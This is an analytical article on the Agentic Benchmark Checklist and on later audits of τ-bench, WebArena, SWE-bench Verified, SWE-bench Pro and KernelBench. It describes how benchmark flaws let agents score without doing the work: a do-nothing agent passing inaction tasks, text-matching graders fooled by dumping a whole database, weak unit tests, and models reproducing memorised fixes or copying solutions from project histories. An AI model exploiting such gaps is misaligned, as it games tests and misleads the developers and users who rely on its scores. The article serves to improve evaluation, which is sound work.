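# The Agentic Benchmark Checklist: auditing the tests used to measure AI agents

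## What the checklist asks and how it scores a benchmark

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is a list of 43 yes-or-no items for judging tests of AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for an agent, with an automatic verdict on each result. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and customers use them to decide what to build or buy, so an error in the verdicts can affect many decisions.

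Zhu, Jin and colleagues introduced the checklist in July 2025 in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which also reports their audit of ten widely used benchmarks. The paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They found faults in most of the ten benchmarks, including some that let an agent score well without doing the work.

### From a task to a verdict

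Slides that Zhu presented under the paper's title use flight booking as an example. A customer wants a ticket from San Francisco to Detroit on 22 August 2025 and has $350 to spend. The agent receives the request and some tools, perhaps one function that searches flights and another that books them. The tools act on an environment, here a simulated airline with a database of flights, fares and reservations. When the agent stops, a grader (a program, or sometimes a second AI model) compares the result with the ground truth, which is the reference answer, end state or test suite that the developers stored in advance. The grader then returns success or failure. The agent's closing message may not be enough to show whether it succeeded. As Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an agent can say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds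 a reservation.

A multiple-choice test doesn't need this machinery because its grader only compares one letter with another. An agent benchmark runs in a software environment that has its own bugs and goes out of date. The agent's results can be database changes, code or paragraphs of text, and no short answer key covers every acceptable one (several flights might fit the budget). ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the team's own blog summary, identifies fragile simulators and missing answer keys as the two difficulties that set agent benchmarks apart from older tests.

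### Two equivalences

Zhu and colleagues sort the faults under two conditions, each of the form "if and only if":

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task ⟺ the agent has the ability that the benchmark claims to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader reports success ⟺ the agent completed the task.

A score is evidence of an ability only when both hold, and each can break in either direction.

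Task validity can fail in two ways. First, an agent may reach the goal by a shortcut, without the ability being tested. If a reservation from an earlier run is still in the airline's database, or if the agent can open the file that holds the expected booking, it can succeed without any skill at booking flights. Second, a capable agent may have no way to succeed, for example because the database contains no flight under $350 that day. A shortcut makes a task invalid even if no agent has taken it yet. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) counted 24 exploitable tasks in AutoLab, a set of agent tasks, and several agents had completed such tasks legitimately. Those runs are evidence of how those agents behaved, but the next agent may take the shortcut.

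Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts a failed task (a false pass) or rejects a completed one (a false fail). Zhu's slides describe a false pass in which faulty code passes every test because no test reaches the faulty branch. Anthropic describes a false fail on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the developers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

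### Where the items came from

The authors collected 78 benchmarks from two sources. The first was release posts, technical reports and papers from eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon) for leading models released between January 2024 and March 2025. The second was benchmarks that had won awards at peer-reviewed venues. The authors kept the 25 that require multistep reasoning or the execution of commands, which excluded quizzes of factual knowledge and simple programming exercises. The paper's table of agent benchmarks lists 17 and includes no stated rule for leaving out the other eight. From the 17, the authors chose ten to audit, all with public code, to cover every type of ability and grading method in the table.

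The items come from the authors' experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing benchmarks, faults that earlier researchers had reported, and advice from older fields. For instance, much of ABC's guidance on code comes from the software-testing literature.

### The items

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* fits all 43 items on one page, in three parts.

Ten items cover task validity. Developers should state the version of every tool, and should keep outside services reachable during a run or handle the failure. To prevent shortcuts, the environment must start clean each time and the agent must have no access to the ground truth. The setup must not change over time, which rules out live websites. Developers should also supply an "oracle solver", a script that completes every task automatically. If the script fails, the task or the grader is broken, so developers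 can find these faults without running an AI model. Anthropic gives similar advice, and adds that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the problem is most likely the task. The last item rules out any other vulnerability in the implementation that lets an agent pass without doing the work.

The checklist has twenty items on outcome validity, which Zhu and colleagues group by grading method. A benchmark is scored only on the items for the methods it uses, so no benchmark is scored on all twenty. Ten items apply to WebArena, which uses several methods, and only one applies to MLE-bench.

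The relevant method for the flight booking is state matching, in which the grader compares the final database with a stored one. The ground truth should include every end state that counts as success, so the grader must accept any affordable flight on the right day. The grader should also check the parts of the database that should not have changed; otherwise an agent could cancel a stranger's ticket and still pass. The required change should be complex enough that an agent cannot match it with a trivial edit or no edit at all.

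A grader that searches the agent's reply for a piece of text should accept other wordings of the right answer and should not reward an agent that lists every possible answer. An AI model that serves as judge needs documented evidence of its accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and it must resist manipulation. Code is commonly graded with unit tests, which run part of a program on chosen inputs and check the output. These tests should be verified and their quality measured, for example by how much of the code they run. Fuzz testing instead uses randomly generated inputs, which should include edge cases and vary in more than their values.

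The checklist includes thirteen reporting items because its authors accept that perfect validity is sometimes out of reach. Developers should publish their data and grading code, guard against models having seen the tasks in training, and say which ability the benchmark measures. They should describe known flaws and estimate how much those flaws change the scores. They should also report statistical uncertainty, a human or other non-AI baseline, and the score of a trivial program, such as an agent that returns immediately without acting. The paper works through all thirteen items on BIRD, a database benchmark. Testing a trivial program takes almost no effort, but only GAIA, of the ten audited benchmarks, got the point for it. Only MLE-bench got the point for statistical uncertainty.

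### The results

Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven fell short on outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. The project website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the percentages.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Outcome | Task | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Builds machine-learning models for past competitions | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
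| Cybench | Solves cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | Serves airline and shop customers | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance software jobs | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in real projects | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
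| BIRD | Turns questions into database queries | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | Carries out requests on websites | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics processors | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

The paper's abstract also states that flaws can distort an agent's measured performance by "up to 100% in relative terms". An absolute error is a difference in percentage points, and a relative error is that difference as a share of a score, but the authors do not say which score. The figure makes sense as a share of the reported score. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a do-nothing agent scores 38%, and its real success rate is arguably 0%, so the relative error is (38 − 0) / 38, or 100%. Using the real score instead would mean dividing by zero. Read this way, the figure is a poor measure of the distortion's size, because an agent that scores 2% for doing nothing also has a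 relative error of 100%. The website's headline figure, up to 40%, matches an absolute error on τ-bench and is easier to interpret.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The counts of seven include every benchmark that misses even one item, since exactly seven score below 100 in each validity column. MLE-bench is among the seven for task validity only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python. The ddkang post describes the seven as having "shortcuts or impossible tasks", but the auditors recorded neither in their notes on MLE-bench and GAIA. The post also uses τ-bench's do-nothing result as its example of a task-validity failure, although τ-bench has a perfect score for task validity. In the paper, the auditors counted that flaw under outcome items. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites the counts as evidence that every benchmark showed some validity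 failure, but Cybench scores 100 on both kinds of validity.

The scoring also weights items unevenly, because items count equally within each part and the overall score is the plain average of the three parts. MLE-bench's one outcome item counts for about 33 points out of 100, while each reporting item counts for about 2.6. KernelBench comes last largely because it missed all three of its outcome items. If the score were points earned over points available, KernelBench would have 15 of 26 and rank above BIRD (14 of 27) and WebArena (15 of 33).

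Equal weighting also doesn't account for the severity of a flaw. SWE-Lancer has a flaw that lets an agent score 100% without solving anything. It fails two task items as a result, which lowers its overall score by less than seven points. It still scores one point higher than SWE-bench Verified, which lost points mostly for limited reporting.

Some benchmarks received points for items that did not apply to them. Zhu and colleagues say that they averaged over applicable items, and they did so for the outcome part. But in the task part, the eight of ten benchmarks that use no outside service all received both points for handling outside services well. Without those two items, BIRD's task score falls from 60 to 50. Cybench likewise earned three reporting points for discussing its flaws because the auditors had found none.

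A larger worry is that a point can reflect what a benchmark's developers wrote more than what anyone tested, because many of the auditors' one-line reasons cite a section of the benchmark's own paper. As a result, some appendix scores conflict with the main text. According to the main text, WebArena uses an AI judge without validating it, but in the appendix it gets the point for validation, with its own paper cited as the reason. SWE-bench Verified gets the point for verified test cases despite an accompanying note that its paper mentions no verification process. KernelBench gets the point for having no exploitable vulnerability despite an earlier note that an agent might read the correct answers out of memory. The appendix shows one score per item and no second rater, so nobody can say how often another auditor would have disagreed.

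Developers who apply ABC to their own work face a stronger version of the same temptation. *BankerToolBench*, a 2026 investment-banking benchmark, reports that it satisfies every relevant item. It also reports that a do-nothing agent scores zero and that its grader matches human grades more consistently than a second human does. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) is more useful to a sceptical reader because its self-assessment identifies the main gap, a missing baseline from human researchers.

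Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist based on 17 benchmarks from one period may not be exhaustive, that new agent abilities may bring new grading problems, and that their findings apply to the versions they examined. They printed a reason beside nearly every score, and without those reasons readers could not see the conflicts described above. In the project's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, they invite new assessments and requests for correction. I think the item-by-item notes are worth keeping even if the totals are discarded, because users can learn from them which fault to look for, and the overall score mostly hides this.

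### Earlier and parallel reviews

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier checklist, applied 46 criteria to 24 AI benchmarks. The criteria came from the literature and from interviews with more than twenty policymakers, developers and researchers. They cover every stage of a benchmark, from design to maintenance, and focus more on documentation and usability than on the faults of a particular grader. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark independently and then had to agree on a score. The team also weighted the criteria equally and admits that developers could game the result by meeting the easy ones. Its findings on statistics resemble ABC's: 14 of the 24 benchmarks lacked both repeated runs and any measure of uncertainty.

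Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is named after, because they thought assessing it needed experts in each field. In November 2025, Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined it in *Measuring what Matters*, using 29 reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Such judgments are not very consistent. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

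These results point to an objection to ABC's first equivalence, that a task is "solvable if and only if the agent has the ability". This assumes that someone can define the ability separately from success on the tasks. That is easy for booking a flight, but harder for a composite such as "agentic capabilities", an example given by Bean and colleagues. It includes skills such as recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format, and an agent may have some of these and lack others. ABC addresses the problem in one reporting item, which requires developers to state how the ability relates to what they measure. All ten benchmarks received that point, so the item did not distinguish clear definitions from vague ones.

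The objection applies more strongly to high scores than to low ones. A program that does nothing has no ability to serve airline customers under any definition of "ability", so a benchmark that passes it is flawed. But a benchmark with full marks for task validity may still measure something other than what its name suggests.

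## τ-bench and WebArena: customer service and web tasks

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is the benchmark on which a program can score 38% by doing nothing. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a smaller version of the same flaw. Other teams have since rechecked the tasks of both benchmarks, and their results show some of what the ABC audit caught and missed.

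### How τ-bench grades a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent as a customer service representative for an airline or an online shop. The agent receives the company's policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent that specify the customer's identity and goal. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The policy forbids changes to a basic economy ticket but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent should look up the reservation, apply both rules and offer to cancel and rebook.

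When the conversation ends, the grader makes two checks and multiplies the results:

reward = (database check) × (text check)

The database check is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored one, and 0 otherwise. The text check is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of required text. In a shop task where the customer asks how much each of two options would save, the required texts are "54.04" and "41.64". Many tasks require no text. The developers wrote each customer's instruction so that only one final database would be correct, which let them grade without human or AI judges. They acknowledge that an agent could earn a full reward without succeeding, for example by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

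Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, see that the policy rules out a refund, and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task doesn't require any particular text in the agent's reply. But an agent that never opens the reservation or answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes it too.

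The developers' own checks were unlikely to reveal this. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with zero or low success rates. This works well for finding impossible or ambiguous tasks, but it would miss a task that anyone can pass, because its success rate would be high.

### What the 38% means

Zhu and colleagues report that the do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% on the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). They also tested an agent that outputs the whole database, and it scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed one more airline task and about four more retail tasks because some required texts are as short as "4", which any sufficiently long output will contain. A real agent can only read the database through lookup tools, so the second result is better evidence of the weakness of text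 matching than of how agents are likely to behave.

τ-bench also has a stricter metric, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. On the retail tasks, a GPT-4o agent fell from about 61% on one attempt to about 25% on eight. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its score is the same for every k. A metric meant to penalise unreliable agents therefore makes inaction look better by comparison.

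On the airline tasks, the GPT-4o agent scored about 35%, slightly less than the do-nothing agent. An agent that passed all 19 inaction tasks would score at least 38%, so GPT-4o must have failed some of them. Unless the conversation broke off before grading, an agent can fail such a task only by changing the database when the stored answer leaves it unchanged. The comparison is therefore evidence that GPT-4o sometimes acted when the benchmark expected it not to. The same reasoning applies to 13 of the 26 entries on *TAU-bench Airline*, a page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which score below 38%.

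Zhu and colleagues write that the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, but that figure applies to the do-nothing agent, not to a real one. A competent agent earns its passes on the 19 tasks by refusing for the right reason. If it does so on all 19, the flaw adds nothing to its score.

The top two entries on the HAL page, o4-mini High and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each score 56%, or 28 tasks out of 50. Each agent solved 9 of the 31 tasks that require action if it passed all 19 inaction tasks, and 28 of the 31 if it passed none, so its success rate on tasks that require action could be anywhere from 29% to 90%. Subtracting 38 points from the score assumes that the agent passed all 19 inaction tasks, which is only the lower end of this range.

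Results for each task would remove this uncertainty, and HAL publishes a chart of them. But they wouldn't show whether an agent that made no changes to the database had checked the policy. To find that out, someone has to read the conversations, or the grader has to check for evidence of a refusal.

### One flaw in two categories

Zhu and colleagues introduce this flaw as a failure of task validity but deduct points for it under outcome validity. WebArena has a similar flaw, and they deduct a point in both categories because an agent that does nothing can succeed there.

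The inconsistency arises because τ-bench has no definition of completion apart from its grading rule, and the same task has two reasonable descriptions. If the task is to leave a non-refundable booking alone, the do-nothing agent completed it and the grader is right, but the task is flawed because it requires no ability. If the task is to check the ticket and tell the customer that no refund is possible, the agent failed and the grader is wrong.

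Some faults clearly belong to either the task or the grader, for example if a task is impossible or a grader rejects a correct answer because of its wording. False passes are harder to classify, because an auditor can often say either that the task was too easy or that the grader was too lenient. It is still useful to check both the task and the grader for faults.

Either diagnosis leads to a workable fix. Developers could require the agent to take an additional action, such as recording the reason for the refusal in the database, or they could make the grader check the agent's message.

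### Later audits of τ-bench

τ-bench also had faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave it full marks for verified answers and for solvable tasks, citing the section of its paper that describes the developers' manual checks. But in December 2025, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues published *SABER*, which included a review by a team at Amazon of every τ-bench task. They estimated that faulty tasks limited scores to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer with two cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", and the grader accepts only one of them.

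Some stored answers broke the airline's own policy. In one task, the answer has the agent issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer doesn't want to do either, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Several other tasks had more than one acceptable final database, for instance with either no checked bags or three free ones, although the ABC audit had given τ-bench the point for covering all successful end states. Yao and colleagues had warned that an agent might earn a full reward without succeeding, and these cases show that an agent could also complete a task correctly and be denied the reward.

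The team released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified, and ran three models on both versions. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last to first. The original ranking meant little, since only six points, or three tasks out of 50, separated first from last. The corrected version also has more detailed customer instructions, so part of each gain may come from clearer requests rather than corrected answers. Even so, GPT-5's rise of more than 33 points is large, and it is in the opposite direction to the error that Zhu and colleagues reported. For a capable agent, τ-bench's main problem may have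 been that it marked correct work as wrong.

HAL reached a similar conclusion. According to its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports results on the remaining 26. The best accuracy is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean one. HAL's count is probably not independent evidence, because both pages link to SABER, whose appendix also lists 24 airline corrections. The 24 faults may not all have caused wrong verdicts. For example, one of SABER's corrections only removes flight searches and a calculation from the stored answer, steps that don't change the database. HAL also withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 after finding that the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test set.

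These corrections did not remove the reward for inaction. SABER lists four airline tasks whose stored answer had no database change, although the customer should have received a cancellation, a flight change or a new booking. On those tasks, the original grader could pass an agent that did nothing and fail one that did the job. Correcting them removes four of the do-nothing agent's passes, but the correct answer to three or four other tasks is now to leave the database alone. If none of these tasks has required text, a do-nothing agent would still score about 36% to 38% on τ-bench Verified.

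HAL's clean set may be worse in this respect. If HAL removed the same 24 tasks that SABER corrected, it removed only four of the 19 inaction tasks. The other 15 would make up 58% of the 26 remaining tasks, and five of the 13 agents on the clean page score below 58%. This estimate is rough because HAL's reasons for excluding tasks don't match SABER's exactly. Running a do-nothing agent once would check it.

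Sierra later released its own revisions. τ²-bench (June 2025) added a telecom domain, but Cuadron and colleagues found that the airline and retail faults remained. τ³-bench followed on 18 March 2026, according to the website of Victor Barres, the first author of the τ²-bench paper. Sierra's code repository, *τ-Bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes, including removing wrong expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits the fixes to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and to contributors including Anthropic.

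Neither document mentions that agents can pass by doing nothing. Sierra says that success on the new banking tasks depends on whether the agent made the correct database updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds. Such a grader still passes an agent that does nothing if the task requires no updates and has no other check. A do-nothing agent therefore probably still passes some airline tasks, though Sierra reports no such test in either document.

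The flaw matters less as agents improve. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe τ²-bench as increasingly saturated, meaning that the best agents fail fewer and fewer of its tasks. On the original 50 airline tasks, an agent that passes 42 (84%) must have solved at least 23 of the 31 that require action, so its score is much less ambiguous than a score of 56%.

### WebArena: text matching and an AI judge

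WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. In some tasks, the agent must change something on a site or open a particular page. In others, it must answer a question, and the grader compares its reply with a stored answer. The grader may require an exact match, look for the stored answer anywhere in the reply, or use a language model to judge whether the two agree.

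Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and searching the response for the stored answer lets an agent pass by copying out the whole page. The AI judge can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8 minutes, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted it.

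WebArena also includes deliberately impossible tasks, whose stored answer is "N/A". The agent should look for the information and report that it isn't available. The judge accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks too. The auditors' note on this breaks off after the figure "4.4", presumably the percentage of tasks that such an agent passes. WebArena's developers had measured their judge's accuracy, but a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still misgrade a blank one.

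Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults raise agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2%, apparently in percentage points. Their case study includes the route example but doesn't show how they calculated the range, so it is unclear which agents or faults produced the low and high figures. The estimate covers only false passes, but exact matching can also cause false fails.

A later audit found many of those. *WebArena Verified* reports a review of all 812 tasks that corrected graders and clarified ambiguous instructions. False fails fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested, though it is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. A team from the software company ServiceNow presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, according to the company's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. The corrections support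 the ABC audit's earlier decision to withhold the points for verified answers and unambiguous tasks.

The new version drops both the AI judge and the search for matching text. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that the agent must return a structured reply with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and any data it found. The grader converts values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. Tasks also specify the format of the answer. One task originally asked for the "full address" of airports near Niagara Falls, which agents interpreted in different ways. The revised task asks for the name, state and zip code, according to ServiceNow's explanation of the changes, *v1.0.0*.

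The separate fields also prevent some false passes. On some tasks, the original grader checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so it could pass an agent that opened the page but never retrieved the data, or one that happened to be there when it ran out of steps. The new grader also checks the task type and outcome that the agent reports, and it uses a log of network traffic to confirm which pages the agent visited and what it changed.

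For impossible tasks, specific codes such as "not found" and "permission denied" replace the catch-all "N/A". An empty reply no longer passes, because it contains no code. But an agent that always reports "not found" without searching could still pass some of these tasks, unless the network log must also contain a search. Testing a do-nothing agent would not reveal this shortcut, so developers who use such codes should also test an agent that returns the same error every time.

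## SWE-bench Verified, KernelBench and SWE-Lancer: code graded by tests

Coding benchmarks can grade an agent by running its code, so they don't have to compare wordings or rely on an AI judge. But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and some check for details the agent couldn't have known. SWE-bench Verified, the best known of these benchmarks, has both problems.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

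SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from a bug report or change request, called an issue, that the project has since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of unit tests on the patched code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

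Many tasks in the original 2023 version of SWE-bench were unfair to agents. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks for the company, with three engineers assigned to each. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

One of the 500 tasks comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the task is to make it handle missing values. A correct fix drops every pair with a missing value. But the test blanks out whole rows, so x and y are always missing together. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes the missing x values and the missing y values separately, then stops with an error if the two lists differ in length. On the test's data the lists are equally long, so the patch passes. If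 only one x is missing, the patch stops with the error. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the lists are the same length again, and the patch would probably fit a curve to mismatched pairs without warning.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps by having GPT-4o write extra tests. The model picked the files, functions and lines where each new test belonged before writing it. The team then ran the new tests on the human fix and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the human fix behaved differently, two authors examined the case and decided whether the original tests were too weak.

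They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%). Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. The team also found a bug in the program that reads the test logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, for example, the program could read a comment as a test name. Fixing this bug exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two corrections overturned 169 passes, so the two groups evidently overlap slightly.

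These corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, or 24.4%. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of the devlo agent with 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%. In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues give 40.9% as the share of changed ranks, but that figure is for SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of 300 tasks. They appear to have swapped the two figures.

The 169 wrong passes average fewer than four for each of the 45 agents, or about 0.75 percentage points of an agent's score. This small difference changed a quarter of the ranks because many agents were within about a point of their neighbours. The true number of weak tasks is probably higher than 26, because the method works only on tasks that some agent has already passed, about 82% of the set, and finds a gap in the tests only if an agent's patch contains an error they miss.

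A patch can also pass reasonable tests and still be unacceptable to the maintainers who run the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. This estimate allows for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. But some of the rejections were for poor style, which the benchmark was not designed to measure, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

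### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In about 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular implementation. One task, from the code checker pylint, is to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. In about 26 more, the tests were too wide. The human fix for one task in sympy, a mathematics library, resolved three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

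Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity. They counted the human fix both as evidence that each task was solvable and as the oracle solver. But the human fix passes even a narrow test, because the project wrote the test to check that fix, so this doesn't show that someone who had read only the issue could pass. To find this fault, an auditor would have to give the issue to a second engineer, or compare the tests with the issue line by line, as OpenAI's reviewers did.

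The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, about three times the share in which Yu and colleagues found false passes. Neither figure is a full count, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, where false passes are hard to notice, and Yu and colleagues looked only at tasks that some agent had passed. METR's results seem to conflict with the comparison. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But the sample is small, and the maintainers may have rejected some working patches for their style.

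Agents were passing some of these 82 flawed tasks. If they could pass none of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them suggests that it used prior knowledge of the project. The tests for that task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

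OpenAI then tested whether models had seen the answers in training. For each task, it had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much.

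Memorised solutions raise scores and unfair tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because unfair tests favour models that have seen the answers. A narrow test may pass only if the code uses a particular function name, which a model can supply if it remembers the original fix but can't work out from the issue alone. The ABC audit had withheld a reporting point because SWE-bench Verified's developers described no measures against contamination, but this didn't affect the benchmark's validity scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

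### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. CAIS adopted the benchmark for its dashboard of AI capabilities.

A day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which its author did with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the required function. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer because the project had a bug that made its "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark's tests dated from before the fix.

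In May 2026 Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each, ran ten model configurations three times, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and an AI judge makes mistakes too, but OpenAI's later audit also found widespread faults in SWE-bench Pro.

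OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes that audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may also have faults.

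OpenAI also reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed only the other tasks would score at most about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain most of those passes, and copying may explain some. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

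OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), less than five months after making it. The company now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. DeepSWE was built roughly this way. Epoch AI, a research group that now tracks DeepSWE results, describes 113 tasks written from scratch, with graders that check how the software behaves without requiring a particular implementation.

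### KernelBench and random inputs

KernelBench tests speed as well as correctness. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and training an AI model involves running kernels an enormous number of times. The agent receives code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a kernel that computes the same function faster. The grader runs the original code and the kernel on random numbers and compares their outputs.

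Testing a kernel on random inputs can miss errors when the output hardly depends on the input. For example, relu(x − 2) returns x − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the grader draws x between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative, so the correct output is always 0. A kernel that ignores x and returns 0 passes, even though the correct output for x = 5 is 3.

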